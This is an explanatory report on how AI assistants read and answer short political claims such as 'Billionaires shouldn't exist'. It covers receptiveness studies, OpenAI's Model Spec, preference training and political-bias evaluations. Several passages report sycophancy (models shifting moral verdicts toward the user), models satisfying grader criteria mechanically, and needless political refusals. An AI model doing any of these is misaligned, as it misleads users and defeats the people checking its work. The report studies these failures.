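An assistant trying not to agree can easily sound hostile. Most of the evidence on how to avoid this comes from arguments between people. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm to recognize language that shows willingness to engage with opposing views. Government executives who scored highly for receptiveness in policy discussions were considered better teammates and advisers. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively attracted fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five co-authors, later lost tenure at Harvard after accusations of falsifying data in four studies, according to GBH News' *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake-up call* (2025). But newer experiments have also found benefits from receptive language.

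*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* includes one set of these and lists the wording that affects a message's score. Phrases such as "I understand" and "I agree" raise the score the most, while negations like "would not" and the words "just", "only" and "simply" lower it. "This is just a processing backlog" would likely annoy someone who is worried about the backlog.

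The researchers taught some liberals and conservatives to write this way to a political opponent. Readers rated the trained writers 3.07 out of 5 on qualities such as being trustworthy and reasonable, compared with 2.52 for untrained writers. The readers' replies also became slightly more receptive. But no list of words guarantees a good reception. When people judged which of two messages was more receptive, they agreed with other readers only about 61% of the time, and the algorithm did no better.

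According to slides from Harvard Kennedy School, untrained people who are told to sound receptive tend to become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person said. Assistants do something similar when they open with "Thank you for sharing your perspective on this complex issue", which would fit any message.

A better way to show understanding is to restate the other person's point. The Shorenstein Center recommends spending a few seconds on this before starting one's own argument. In an example in the Harvard Gazette (2026), someone says that the other person is worried about how the cabinet hardware will affect the look of the new building before turning down their request for better hardware, so the other person can tell that the speaker listened.

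*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested restatement in political arguments. The study paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three ways to rephrase their messages: restating the partner's point, affirming that the partner's view was legitimate, or being more polite. People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

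The partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about four percentage points higher. Their willingness to respect their opponents in general also rose by 2.5 points, or about six after four suggestions. Their views on guns changed no more than in unassisted chats, so people can apparently feel better understood without anyone winning the argument. The benefits had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again nearly three months later. The results combine the three techniques, so they don't show how much restating helped.

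An assistant can't copy all of this. Argyle and colleagues' example of affirming someone's view is "I can see you care a lot about this issue", but an assistant can't tell that from a three-word message. It should restate the claim without guessing at the user's feelings.

### Sounding receptive without giving way

Asking a model to be more receptive can change its conclusions as well as its tone. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. They compared a model's verdict on the user's own account with its verdict on a neutral, third-person version, using a score on which 0.5 means the model didn't favour the user. Instructing Claude Sonnet 5 to be receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model wrote its answer first and then reworded it without changing the verdict, the score was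 0.48.

In a separate experiment, 200 people compared replies with more receptive versions that still told the person they were in the wrong. The rewrites raised ratings of human comments by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale but ratings of models' replies by only 0.13, probably because the models' replies were already fairly receptive. The replies gave moral advice rather than discussing politics, but an assistant could use the same order for political claims and settle the facts before the tone.

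Users don't seem to need an assistant to pretend it cares. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) felt understood when a chatbot engaged with their thoughts in depth or remembered relevant details, even though they doubted it cared. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), some people felt understood by an emotionally supportive chatbot, while others found it patronizing. One participant wanted "simple direct responses, not a pop psych opinion".

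A reply can also be so tactful that the user can't tell what the assistant thinks. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked with chatbots that were instructed to either agree or disagree with them. When asked which their chatbot had done, about 27% answered incorrectly, though some of the chatbots may not have followed their instructions well. An assistant should therefore say plainly which facts it is asserting and which judgement it is leaving to the user.

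Users are less likely to believe an assistant's facts if they decide it is against their side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that immigrants' jobs come at the expense of native workers. Without any warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read the strongest warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. These people stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more than those who saw no warning.

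The warning came before the conversation, so this doesn't prove that a scare quote or a moral reminder would have the same effect. But users probably wouldn't ignore such signs, so an assistant has good reason to avoid them when correcting a mistake.

### Poor and better replies

The table shows how a reply to each message can fail in either direction.

| | "Billionaires shouldn't exist." | "Immigration is out of control." |
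|---|---|---|
| Takes over the framing | "Yes, hoarding on this scale is indefensible. Here is how governments could end it." | "Yes, the influx has overwhelmed the country. Here is how governments could stop it." |
| Signals disapproval | "Many progressives say billionaires 'shouldn't exist'. It's important to remember that they are people too." | "Many conservatives say immigration is 'out of control'. It's important to remember that immigrants are people too." |

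The replies in the first row are more extreme than the users' messages. Neither user mentioned hoarding or an influx, or asked how to end or stop anything. The replies in the second row guess the user's politics, put their words in scare quotes, and defend people whom the user hasn't attacked.

Here is a better reply to the first user:

> "I'll take this as a point about taxing very large fortunes more, though you may have meant something else. Most of this wealth is in shares, and many countries tax the gains only when the owner sells. A yearly wealth tax would reach them sooner. Most European countries that had one in 1990 have dropped it, though Norway, Spain and Switzerland still have one. Whether anyone should own a billion is a separate question. Some people think it gives one person too much power, and others think people are entitled to whatever they earn lawfully."

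For the second user, suppose the country is the invented one from earlier, with falling immigration and a growing asylum backlog:

> "I'll take this as a point about how the asylum system is run, but you may have meant something else. The number of people waiting for a decision has doubled, while total immigration has fallen for two years. How many people the country should admit is a separate question. Some people think it should put current residents' interests first, and others think it has a duty to people who need somewhere to go."

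Both replies first restate the claim, no more strongly than the user did, and mark this reading as an assumption. They then give facts that support the user's complaint and facts that complicate it, without putting "but remember" before the less welcome ones. The value judgement comes last, in its own sentences, so a user who disagrees about values can still accept the facts.

The replies also depart from some advice for arguments between people. The Shorenstein Center suggests hedging even when you feel very certain. That may be good manners when people disagree about values, but an assistant that knows immigration has fallen shouldn't say that it has "perhaps" fallen. The Center also recommends finding common ground, but an assistant shouldn't invent it where there is none.

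Each user might also get a fact wrong. The first might write that a small wealth tax would pay for the entire health service, and the second that immigration goes up every year. A poor correction guesses where the belief came from, as in "Viral posts often make this look simple" or "It's understandable to feel that way when the news is full of asylum hotels." The user then has to defend their judgement as well as their claim. A better correction states the fact without using "no" or "not", as in "A tax that size would pay for only a fraction of the health service" or "Immigration has fallen for the past two years." Either tells the user more than "That isn't true" would. If the user mentions a particular post or article, the assistant can say what that source got wrong.

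Comparing an assistant's replies to users on opposite sides is a useful check. In the simulated debates of *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), models were 36.5 percentage points more likely to adopt arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing users. The two sides made different arguments, and some may have been better than others. Still, an assistant with this tendency might write the first row of the table for one user and the second row for the other.

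### Is neutral wording possible?

Critics may say that replacing a user's words with neutral ones is a political choice. "How the asylum system is run" presents an alarm as a management problem, and "taxing very large fortunes more" presents a claim about justice as a budget question. People often say "illegal immigrants" to stress that someone broke the law, or "undocumented migrants" to avoid stressing it. "People without permission to stay" is more precise than either, but it leaves out the condemnation, which suits one side better than the other.

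Macmillan-Scott and colleagues needed neutral questions to compare with their loaded ones, so they took them from national election surveys, which they describe as only the closest available approximation. Compared with these questions, wording from the side liberals tend to favour moved the models' answers by 0.74 points, while wording from the other side moved them by 0.23. The models' own leanings might explain the difference, but so might survey questions that weren't quite neutral.

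Repeating each user's terms isn't neutral either, because people on opposite sides would get different accounts of the same facts. The assistant has to choose some wording, but it can choose on the same grounds for everyone. Where possible, it should use a specific description that both sides would accept as accurate, such as "asylum claims waiting for a decision". Ordinary words like "billionaires" and "immigration" don't need replacing. If the dispute is about the label itself, the assistant can give the figures and say that whether they amount to "out of control" depends on how much control the user expects. Quotation marks are fine there because the reply is discussing the phrase.

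The assistant also shouldn't restate a claim so neutrally that it loses its point. If the first user seems to be making a moral claim, "You think nobody should be that rich" is a better restatement than anything about tax rates. For the second user, "You think the government has lost its grip on immigration" keeps the complaint without adding hostility to immigrants. If either user wants help writing a speech or a letter in their own name, the assistant can use that user's own wording, since readers will take the opinion as the user's.

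## The rules and training that shape how models read users

An assistant's developer largely determines whether it guesses, asks or argues when it gets a short political claim, because the developer writes the rules and chooses how to train the model to follow them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in the Model Spec. The first version came out in 2024 and the latest on 29 October 2026.

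OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models increasingly face situations their instructions don't cover, so they need to understand human intentions and values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new text treats "faithfulness to human intent" as the foundation. It also has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The rules OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier are therefore still a good guide to its approach, although it has since adjusted some defaults.

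Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level rule. Users and developers can override a user-level rule only with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override a guideline. The three rules that matter most for short contested claims each have a different level.

| Rule | Level | One of OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assume best intentions | Root | "legal insider trading" |
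| Take an objective point of view | User | "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" |
| State assumptions or ask | Guideline | "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?" |

### Assuming best intentions

A user who types only "legal insider trading" gives the assistant as little context as either political message does. Insider trading usually refers to a crime, but company executives can legally buy and sell their own firm's shares if they follow certain rules. OpenAI wants the assistant to explain this. In its example of a bad reply, the assistant refuses to help and calls insider trading illegal and unethical. When some reasonable readings of a request are acceptable and others aren't, the assistant should assume the best and not judge the user.

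OpenAI describes three mild biases that should guide the assistant's interpretation. The assistant should generally assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and so avoid needless questions. It should assume positive intent. Without evidence to the contrary, it should also assume that users have a weak preference for things like kindness, truth and human flourishing.

The insider trading example is easy because the user typed the word "legal". Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in 2026 have answers so obvious that they teach little about difficult cases. The assistant is allowed to discuss every reading of "Billionaires shouldn't exist," including seizing the fortunes, so a rule for separating acceptable requests from unacceptable ones doesn't help it choose among them.

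The rule is more useful for preventing lectures. In another example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the bad reply begins with ethical questions the user should consider. An assistant makes the same mistake when it answers "Immigration is out of control" with a reminder about prejudice.

The other biases are less reliable guides to political claims. Assuming that everyone thinks like an average person has the same weakness as always choosing the most popular reading. An assistant that assumes a preference for kindness might tell the second user that they obviously want a humane asylum system, when they never said so.

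### Stating an assumption or asking

When someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the assistant to list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester. Asking "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" before answering counts as a violation.

When someone asks who is on the Giants' roster, the assistant can first ask which team they mean. The user could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. The assistant may skip the question if its memory shows that the user is a San Francisco fan, but it shouldn't guess without context.

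OpenAI doesn't explain why the two cases differ, but it generally tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Presumably one particular Rochester is a much safer guess than any one of the three teams. The assistant should usually attempt an answer and mention what information would improve it, unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

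The political messages fall between these examples. Neither has one reading that is safe to assume, but a reply can easily say which reading it is answering. OpenAI's general instruction therefore favours stating an assumption here, as the earlier calculations did. Models often don't do this on their own. Su and Cardie found that most of the models they tested answered nearly every question directly.

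Memory is also less helpful with politics than with sport. Knowing that a user supports the San Francisco team almost settles which Giants they mean, but knowing that they vote for a right-wing party doesn't settle whether "out of control" refers to asylum procedures or total numbers. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports that the October 2026 revision adds guidance on memory and personalization, so models are evidently expected to use such information.

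In a smaller example, a patient wants to know what to ask their nurse before a procedure. The assistant shouldn't reply "You should ask her", because the patient never said the nurse was a woman. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't write "as a progressive" to the first political user or "as a conservative" to the second.

### Taking an objective point of view

By default, OpenAI's models should answer factual questions from reliable evidence and chat casually about personal tastes. On most moral questions, they should give relevant context and the main perspectives without taking a side. But they should clearly say that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong.

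In one example, which is close to the message about billionaires, a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The assistant says that higher taxes could pay for public services and that supporters consider them fair, but that opponents expect less investment and more money moving abroad.

Under a companion rule, the assistant should generally make the case for any side when a user asks it to. If a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," the assistant should argue that taxes pay for essential services, and replying "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" would break the rules. "Change my mind" is a request for an argument, which is missing from "Billionaires shouldn't exist" and "Immigration is out of control."

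### Where the rules pull apart

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that user-level defaults such as objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes." Anyone who wants the assistant to take a different stance has to ask for it. OpenAI also tells its models to look for implied requests, since people often paste in an error message without saying that they want it explained, and a bare political claim can look like an implied request for a debate. Under the rule on defaults, though, the assistant shouldn't argue against a user on a hunch that they would enjoy it, or take their side because they seem to want support.

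A reply that takes no side can still be the wrong kind of reply. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI labels the question a request for reassurance. It wants the assistant to give a friendly yes, and counts a long reflection on the nation's failings as a violation. Someone who types "Immigration is out of control" after hours on hold with a visa office may want something similar, which a survey of perspectives on migration would not provide.

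Separating factual from moral questions is also difficult, because both political claims mix facts with values. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This clarification makes separating facts from values more important, because the assistant must find a premise before it can test it. A user who says the government has lost control of immigration may not have said anything false, even if total immigration has fallen.

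The rules also conflict over questions. OpenAI accepts "Why do you ask?" as part of a good reply to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In reply to a bare claim, the same question would be risky because it asks about the user's motive. Another of OpenAI's acceptable replies ends with "What's your take on it?", which would be odd after a bare claim because the user has just given their take.

Even when a user explicitly says "Change my mind", there are limits on how the assistant may persuade them. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for a certain candidate and wants the assistant to change his view. The assistant may give him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but not persuasion tailored to him. OpenAI reasons that people could otherwise get tailored persuasion by posing as someone they wanted to manipulate.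 So if either political user adds "Change my mind", the assistant should argue the case without drawing on what it remembers about their job, family or fears, though those memories may help it work out what they meant.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a message, then considering which way of responding would be best overall. This method suits short claims well. The constitution also favours neutral over loaded terms and discourages Claude from volunteering opinions on divisive issues.

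OpenAI's example about the tooth fairy uses similar reasoning. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the assistant should reply that some people believe in it and some don't, since the user may be a parent with a child listening. That vagueness is sensible for the tooth fairy, but it would leave users misinformed about immigration figures.

### Rules that models don't yet follow

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of how its models behave. In OpenAI's account, training can lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, or never cover an unusual case. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then fail in an unfamiliar situation. For example, it might learn to write "supporters say" and "critics say" whenever a message contains the word "immigration," without identifying what the user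 is claiming. That habit would work for ordinary policy questions but not for someone complaining about a late visa.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers follow their developers' published rules. An automated system extracted more than 100 statements from the rules, wrote prompts to test each one, and had models judge the replies. Compliance gaps reached 20%, even though a developer's own models were among the judges. The audit set a fairly low bar, since a model only had to satisfy its developer's rules as the developer's own models interpret them. It can also miss errors that the judge and the tested model share, such as reading a mild opinion as a strong one.

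*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own test suite for measuring how well models follow the Spec. The suite uses a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible. OpenAI believes the results show real and broad improvement over time, though older models are at a slight disadvantage because they are judged against newer rules. This approach is useful for finding neglected rules, but it can't show much about how a model handles one rule across many political claims.

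Changes to a model's style can also affect how it handles ambiguity. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasing phrases such as "If you want…". In October, it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans, while leaving the main model on Plus and Pro unchanged. Most users will probably welcome both changes, but training for brevity could also lead a model to stop stating its assumptions, which Baan and colleagues often found missing from short answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether these updates had that effect.

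### Why training can reward a silent guess

After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further on people's preferences. Raters see a message with two possible replies and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies in a way that predicts these choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that score highly. A common formula is

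P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. The more often raters prefer A, the larger the gap between the scores.

Raters usually don't know what the user meant, so they supply their own reading. Suppose they compare a full answer about taxes with a clarifying question as responses to "Billionaires shouldn't exist." As in the earlier invented figures, 52% think the message is about taxes, and suppose 90% of them prefer the full answer. The other raters read the message differently, but suppose half of them still choose the full answer because it looks more useful than a question. Overall, 71% of raters prefer the full answer, which guesses the user's meaning without saying so, and the reward model scores it 0.89 higher than the question.

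Now suppose each rater knows what the user meant and sees how the conversation continued. If 90% prefer the full answer when it fits and only 10% when it doesn't, the overall preference falls to 52% and the lead to 0.06, so the assistant has almost no reason to prefer guessing. The figures would be the same if the assistant answered "Immigration is out of control" with a full explanation of border procedures and 52% of raters took the claim to be about those procedures.

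These numbers are invented, but Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tested the idea behind them in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspected that models assume one interpretation because raters judge each reply only on the conversation so far. They therefore simulated the next few turns for users who meant different things, and favored the replies that led to the right answers. On ambiguous factual questions, this produced a 5% improvement in a combined measure of how many correct answers the model found and how few wrong ones it gave. The gain is modest, and political claims are harder because they may have no single right answer.

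Preference training could also teach a model the raters' politics. If most raters hear "out of control" as hostile to immigrants, replies that address that reading will win most comparisons, and the model will learn to treat it as the default, even for users in countries where the phrase mainly suggests queues. Telling raters what each user meant would reduce this problem if the users come from different political groups and countries.

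### Changing what training rewards

Developers can reward a reply for covering several readings. In *Reasoning About Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list several interpretations in one response, each with its own answer. Their rewards used several valid answers to each request instead of one. The trained models covered more of the valid answers than the alternatives did, both on conversational questions and on requests that a model must translate into a formal language, such as database queries. Human judges also found that the stated interpretations matched the accompanying answers well.

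This approach doesn't transfer directly to politics. A database query has a limited set of sensible interpretations that researchers can list in advance, but nobody has such a list for "Billionaires shouldn't exist." If the reward counted only coverage, the assistant would learn to mention confiscation to everyone. The reward would also need to penalize readings that few users intend, or overly long replies. A response to this message might earn full marks for covering taxes and economic justice, but lose some if it added a paragraph about confiscation.

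Consistency training aims to stop irrelevant cues from changing a model's answer. In one version, the model answers a neutral prompt, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt also contains an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preferred conclusion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found that this reduced sycophancy. This method resembles Bhalla and Gligorić's instruction to consider what the model would say if the user had suggested the opposite, but the comparison happens during training.

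For political claims, it is hard to decide which differences between prompts shouldn't affect the reply. Two users who make opposite claims about immigration should get the same facts, but if one means asylum procedures and the other means total numbers, they need different figures first. Training the assistant to give both the same reply would make it worse at answering either user. Such training also can't correct a slant in the answer to the neutrally worded prompt. If that answer describes large fortunes as hoarding, the assistant will learn to use that word in its replies to every version of the prompt.

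A developer could instead have an LLM grader reward replies that follow written criteria, such as stating the claim no more strongly than the user did. This makes the developer's choices easier to inspect than thousands of raters' preferences. But a model can learn to satisfy the criteria mechanically, for instance by opening every reply with "I'll take this as a point about", even when the user has asked a clear question. The training examples should therefore include messages that need no stated assumption, and the grader should penalize replies that state one anyway.

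### Judging the reply instead of the user

Safety training used to depend heavily on guessing why someone was asking. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI had trained its models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This works for openly malicious requests but is brittle when the intent is unclear. It is also poorly suited to subjects like biology and cybersecurity, where a detailed answer could help an attacker even if a general one may be harmless.

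Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to judge whether the output is safe. The reward for a reply is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, a general answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer. Yuan and colleagues found that this training made models more helpful and safer, particularly on requests with both good and bad uses. The remaining failures were less severe. In September 2025, OpenAI changed the refusal style in the Model Spec to match.

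The same approach is useful for the two political messages, even though they don't ask for anything dangerous. The assistant can check whether its reply would be accurate and fair for everyone likely to send the message, without first deciding whether this user resents the rich or dislikes foreigners. The earlier reply about who owns the banks passes this test.

Critics can object that a system that ignores intent will miss real warning signs. Suppose a user types "Billionaires shouldn't exist" and then asks when a particular billionaire leaves the office, which entrance they use and whether they travel with guards. Another user types "Immigration is out of control" and asks when the staff at an asylum hotel change shifts. Each answer might look harmless alone, and a grader that checks one reply at a time could approve them all.

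The objection is strong against a system that judges replies in isolation, but a grader can judge the output in context. Whether it is safe to reveal someone's movements depends on what the user has said about them, so the grader should see the whole conversation. Intent also still matters in the Model Spec. In an example about growing a dangerous pathogen, OpenAI says a flat refusal is appropriate if the user's intent is malicious. OpenAI also rules out tips for getting away with shoplifting but allows the assistant to tell a shopkeeper about common methods, while acknowledging that a thief could misuse them.

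Warning signs of an attack come from requests and threats, not from political opinions. A user who asks about a hotel's security deserves closer attention whether they think there are too many immigrants or too few. If the assistant treated a short statement of either opinion as a warning sign by itself, it would suspect many innocent people and still miss an attacker who never mentioned politics.

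## Measuring whether an interpretation was good

Only the user knows what they meant by a short political claim, so nobody can check an assistant's interpretation just by reading the conversation. Suppose the assistant answers "Immigration is out of control" with figures on the asylum backlog. The reply may be accurate, polite and balanced, but the conversation doesn't show whether the user meant the backlog or the total number of arrivals.

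Other people can work out some of what a user meant. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) gave two people a mixture of real and artificial political prompts and asked them to label each one's topic, stance and purpose. On the real prompts, their agreement with the intended labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.99 for topic and 0.84 for stance, but only 0.49 for purpose. They easily recognized requests for help with writing (0.97), but had much more trouble recognizing requests for information (0.40) or an opinion (0.27).

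Most of these disagreements were over questions such as "Is mass immigration generally beneficial to the host country?", which Chalkidis counted as requests for an opinion and the annotators read as requests for information. But a language model labeled the real prompts, with corrections by Chalkidis, and nobody asked the users what they wanted. Chalkidis suspects that many of them did want information, in which case the annotators were right.

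### Asking the author

The obvious solution is to have people record what they mean before a model sees their message, then check whether the model recovers it. Liu and colleagues' stance preservation rate works this way, except that models wrote the messages. Human writers could record both the content and the purpose of their messages, such as "the asylum queue is too long, and I want to know whether it's getting worse."

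Researchers should record what a user meant before the user sees the model's response, because a user who reads a good paragraph about the backlog may decide that this was what they had in mind all along. But some people mean nothing more definite than the words they typed. If they have to choose between "tax large fortunes" and "change the economy", they will pick one, and the researchers will then mark a model wrong for missing a distinction the user never made. Users therefore need to be able to choose "both" or "nothing that specific".

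Researchers can also have the assistant restate the claim, then ask the claim's author to rate the restatement. *ReviewScore* (2025), a paper about detecting misinformed peer reviews, has a five-point scale that would suit this. A restatement gets 5 if it needs no essential change, 4 if one or two minor details are wrong, 3 if more than two are, 2 if it has one or two major errors, and 1 if it has more. Authors could apply this scale more consistently than they could answer a vague question about whether they felt understood.

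An author may give a high rating to an interpretation that flatters them but isn't what they meant. For example, someone who typed "Billionaires shouldn't exist" out of irritation may like being told that they were making a point about political equality. One remedy is to show the author several restatements, including a milder one, a stronger one and a steelman, and ask which is closest to what they meant when they wrote the message. An author who picks the steelman may still be flattering themselves, but researchers can compare that choice with what the author recorded earlier.

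### Imitating the other side

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011, adapting Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as a person. Someone answers questions as if they held an ideology they reject, and people who hold it try to tell these answers from genuine ones. If they can't, the imitator understands the ideology well enough to explain it as its supporters would. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic instructs Claude to be able to pass this test when a user asks it to describe opposing views.

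The results mean little without a comparison to real answers. If conservative judges accept 65% of a model's imitations as genuine but only 70% of the answers from real conservatives, the model has almost passed, even though 65% sounds mediocre by itself.

The test can show whether a model relies on a caricature of one side, which would make it likely to misread anyone on that side. However, it measures knowledge of a group, and an assistant has to interpret one person. A model might write a strong case for cutting immigration and still be wrong to assume that a particular user would agree with it. The judges may also reward stereotypes. Dias and colleagues found that partisans underestimate the variety of views in their own party, so conservative judges might reject a genuine conservative who wants more visas and accept a model that gives the standard answer.

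### Comparing mirrored messages

Another method is to compare a model's replies to matching prompts from the left and the right. Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. A Claude model grades whether both replies engage with the request with similar depth and quality, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether the model refused.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports newer results. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade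 the user of something, tasks in which the user has already told the model what they want.

A model can treat two users equally and still misunderstand both. If it assumed the first user wanted confiscation and the second disliked immigrants, then gave them equally long and thoughtful warnings, a grader comparing the replies might find nothing wrong. Comparing replies to mirrored messages is a good way to expose a double standard, such as answering one user and questioning the other, but it can't show that a standard applied to both is good.

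Claims that differ only in political leaning are also hard to find. The two messages in this report have opposite political leanings but different subjects, so some differences between the replies are reasonable. "Immigration is out of control" and "Immigration is far too restricted" share a subject, but the facts may support one more than the other.

### Checking the probabilities

A model that gives a probability for each reading is calibrated if the readings it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Checking this helps detect overconfidence, but it takes a lot of data because even a perfectly calibrated model could by chance be right anywhere from 61 to 79 times in 100 such readings.

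Calibration also doesn't require the model to learn anything about a particular user. In the earlier invented figures for "Billionaires shouldn't exist," 52% of users meant taxes, 39% meant the economic system and 9% meant seizure. A model that gave these same three numbers to everyone who typed the sentence would be perfectly calibrated, even if it ignored the rest of every conversation. The Brier score accounts for this by also rewarding a model for telling users apart:

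Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to reading i, and oᵢ is 1 if the user meant that reading and 0 if not. Σ means the sum over all the readings. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

- A model that is always certain the user means taxes scores 0 for 52% of users and 2 for the rest, an average of 0.96.
- A model that always answers 52%, 39% and 9% averages 0.57.
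- For users who add "What tax rate would that take?", a model that changes its answer to 78%, 20% and 2% averages 0.35.

The same calculation works for the immigration message, but it covers only the probabilities a model reports. A model might put the hostile reading at 9% when asked and then write a reply that treats that reading as certain, so researchers should check the reply as well.

### OpenAI's political bias evaluation

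OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) contains the most detailed published scheme for judging how a reply treats a political user. The scheme uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, taken from American party platforms and cultural issues. The questions on each topic come in five versions: liberal and emotionally charged, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative, and conservative and charged. On the border, the charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", the neutral one is about what role the border plays, and the charged conservative one includes "we're losing control" and a question about using the military.

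OpenAI studied its models' replies and identified five forms of bias, which it calls axes. The examples here are invented.

| Axis | "Billionaires shouldn't exist." | "Immigration is out of control." |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation: dismissing the user's view in political terms | "People who say billionaires 'shouldn't exist' are usually just angry." | "People who say immigration is 'out of control' are usually just angry." |
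| User escalation: amplifying the user's stance | "Yes, they are bleeding the country dry." | "Yes, the country is being overrun." |
| Personal political expression: giving opinions as the model's own | "I think nobody should be that rich." | "I think too many people are coming." |
| Asymmetric coverage: leaving out legitimate views | Gives only the case for a wealth tax | Gives only the case for lower immigration |
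| Political refusal: declining without a good reason | "I can't discuss wealth and politics." | "I can't discuss immigration." |

An LLM grader, GPT-5 thinking, scored each reply from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. OpenAI wrote model answers to help define the standard and check the grader, and even those answers scored above 0. OpenAI's older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had what it calls worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than the older models and did better on every axis.

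All the models were close to objective when the question was neutral or mildly slanted, and moderately biased when it was charged. Charged liberal questions increased bias the most. The bias was usually a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation. Refusals were rare, as was user invalidation, which means belittling the user, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.

OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies showed signs of political bias. The rate is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions, so it is weak evidence of how the models answer those questions. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) suggested that the public probably sees more bias than the researchers found. The results cover text conversations in American English without web search, and OpenAI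 has since replaced the models.

The evaluation measures how a reply treats the user, not whether the model interpreted them correctly. If the second user meant the asylum backlog and got a balanced, courteous account of total immigration, the reply would do well on all five axes despite addressing the wrong subject. User escalation comes closest to measuring interpretation, because a model that misreads a mild view as a strong one may amplify it. But a sycophantic model could read the view correctly and write the same reply, and the score doesn't distinguish these causes. The prompts are also questions, which give the model more evidence of what the user wants than a bare claim does.

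### Two kinds of error

A test that does measure understanding can still mislead if it reports only how often a model was right. Suppose 100 people each send one of the two short messages, and ten of them mean something extreme, either that the state should seize fortunes or that they dislike immigrants. One model always assumes the mild meaning. Another looks for extreme meanings and identifies eight of the ten, but also wrongly flags 18 of the 90 mild messages.

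| | Always reads mildly | Looks for extreme meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Mild messages read correctly | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Extreme messages read correctly | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right overall | 90% | 80% |
| Flags that are correct | No flags | 8 of 26 (31%) |

The model that never detects an extreme view has the higher overall accuracy. If the test instead averaged the success rates for mild and extreme messages, the second model would score higher, 80% to 50%, even though more than two-thirds of the people it flagged did not hold extreme views.

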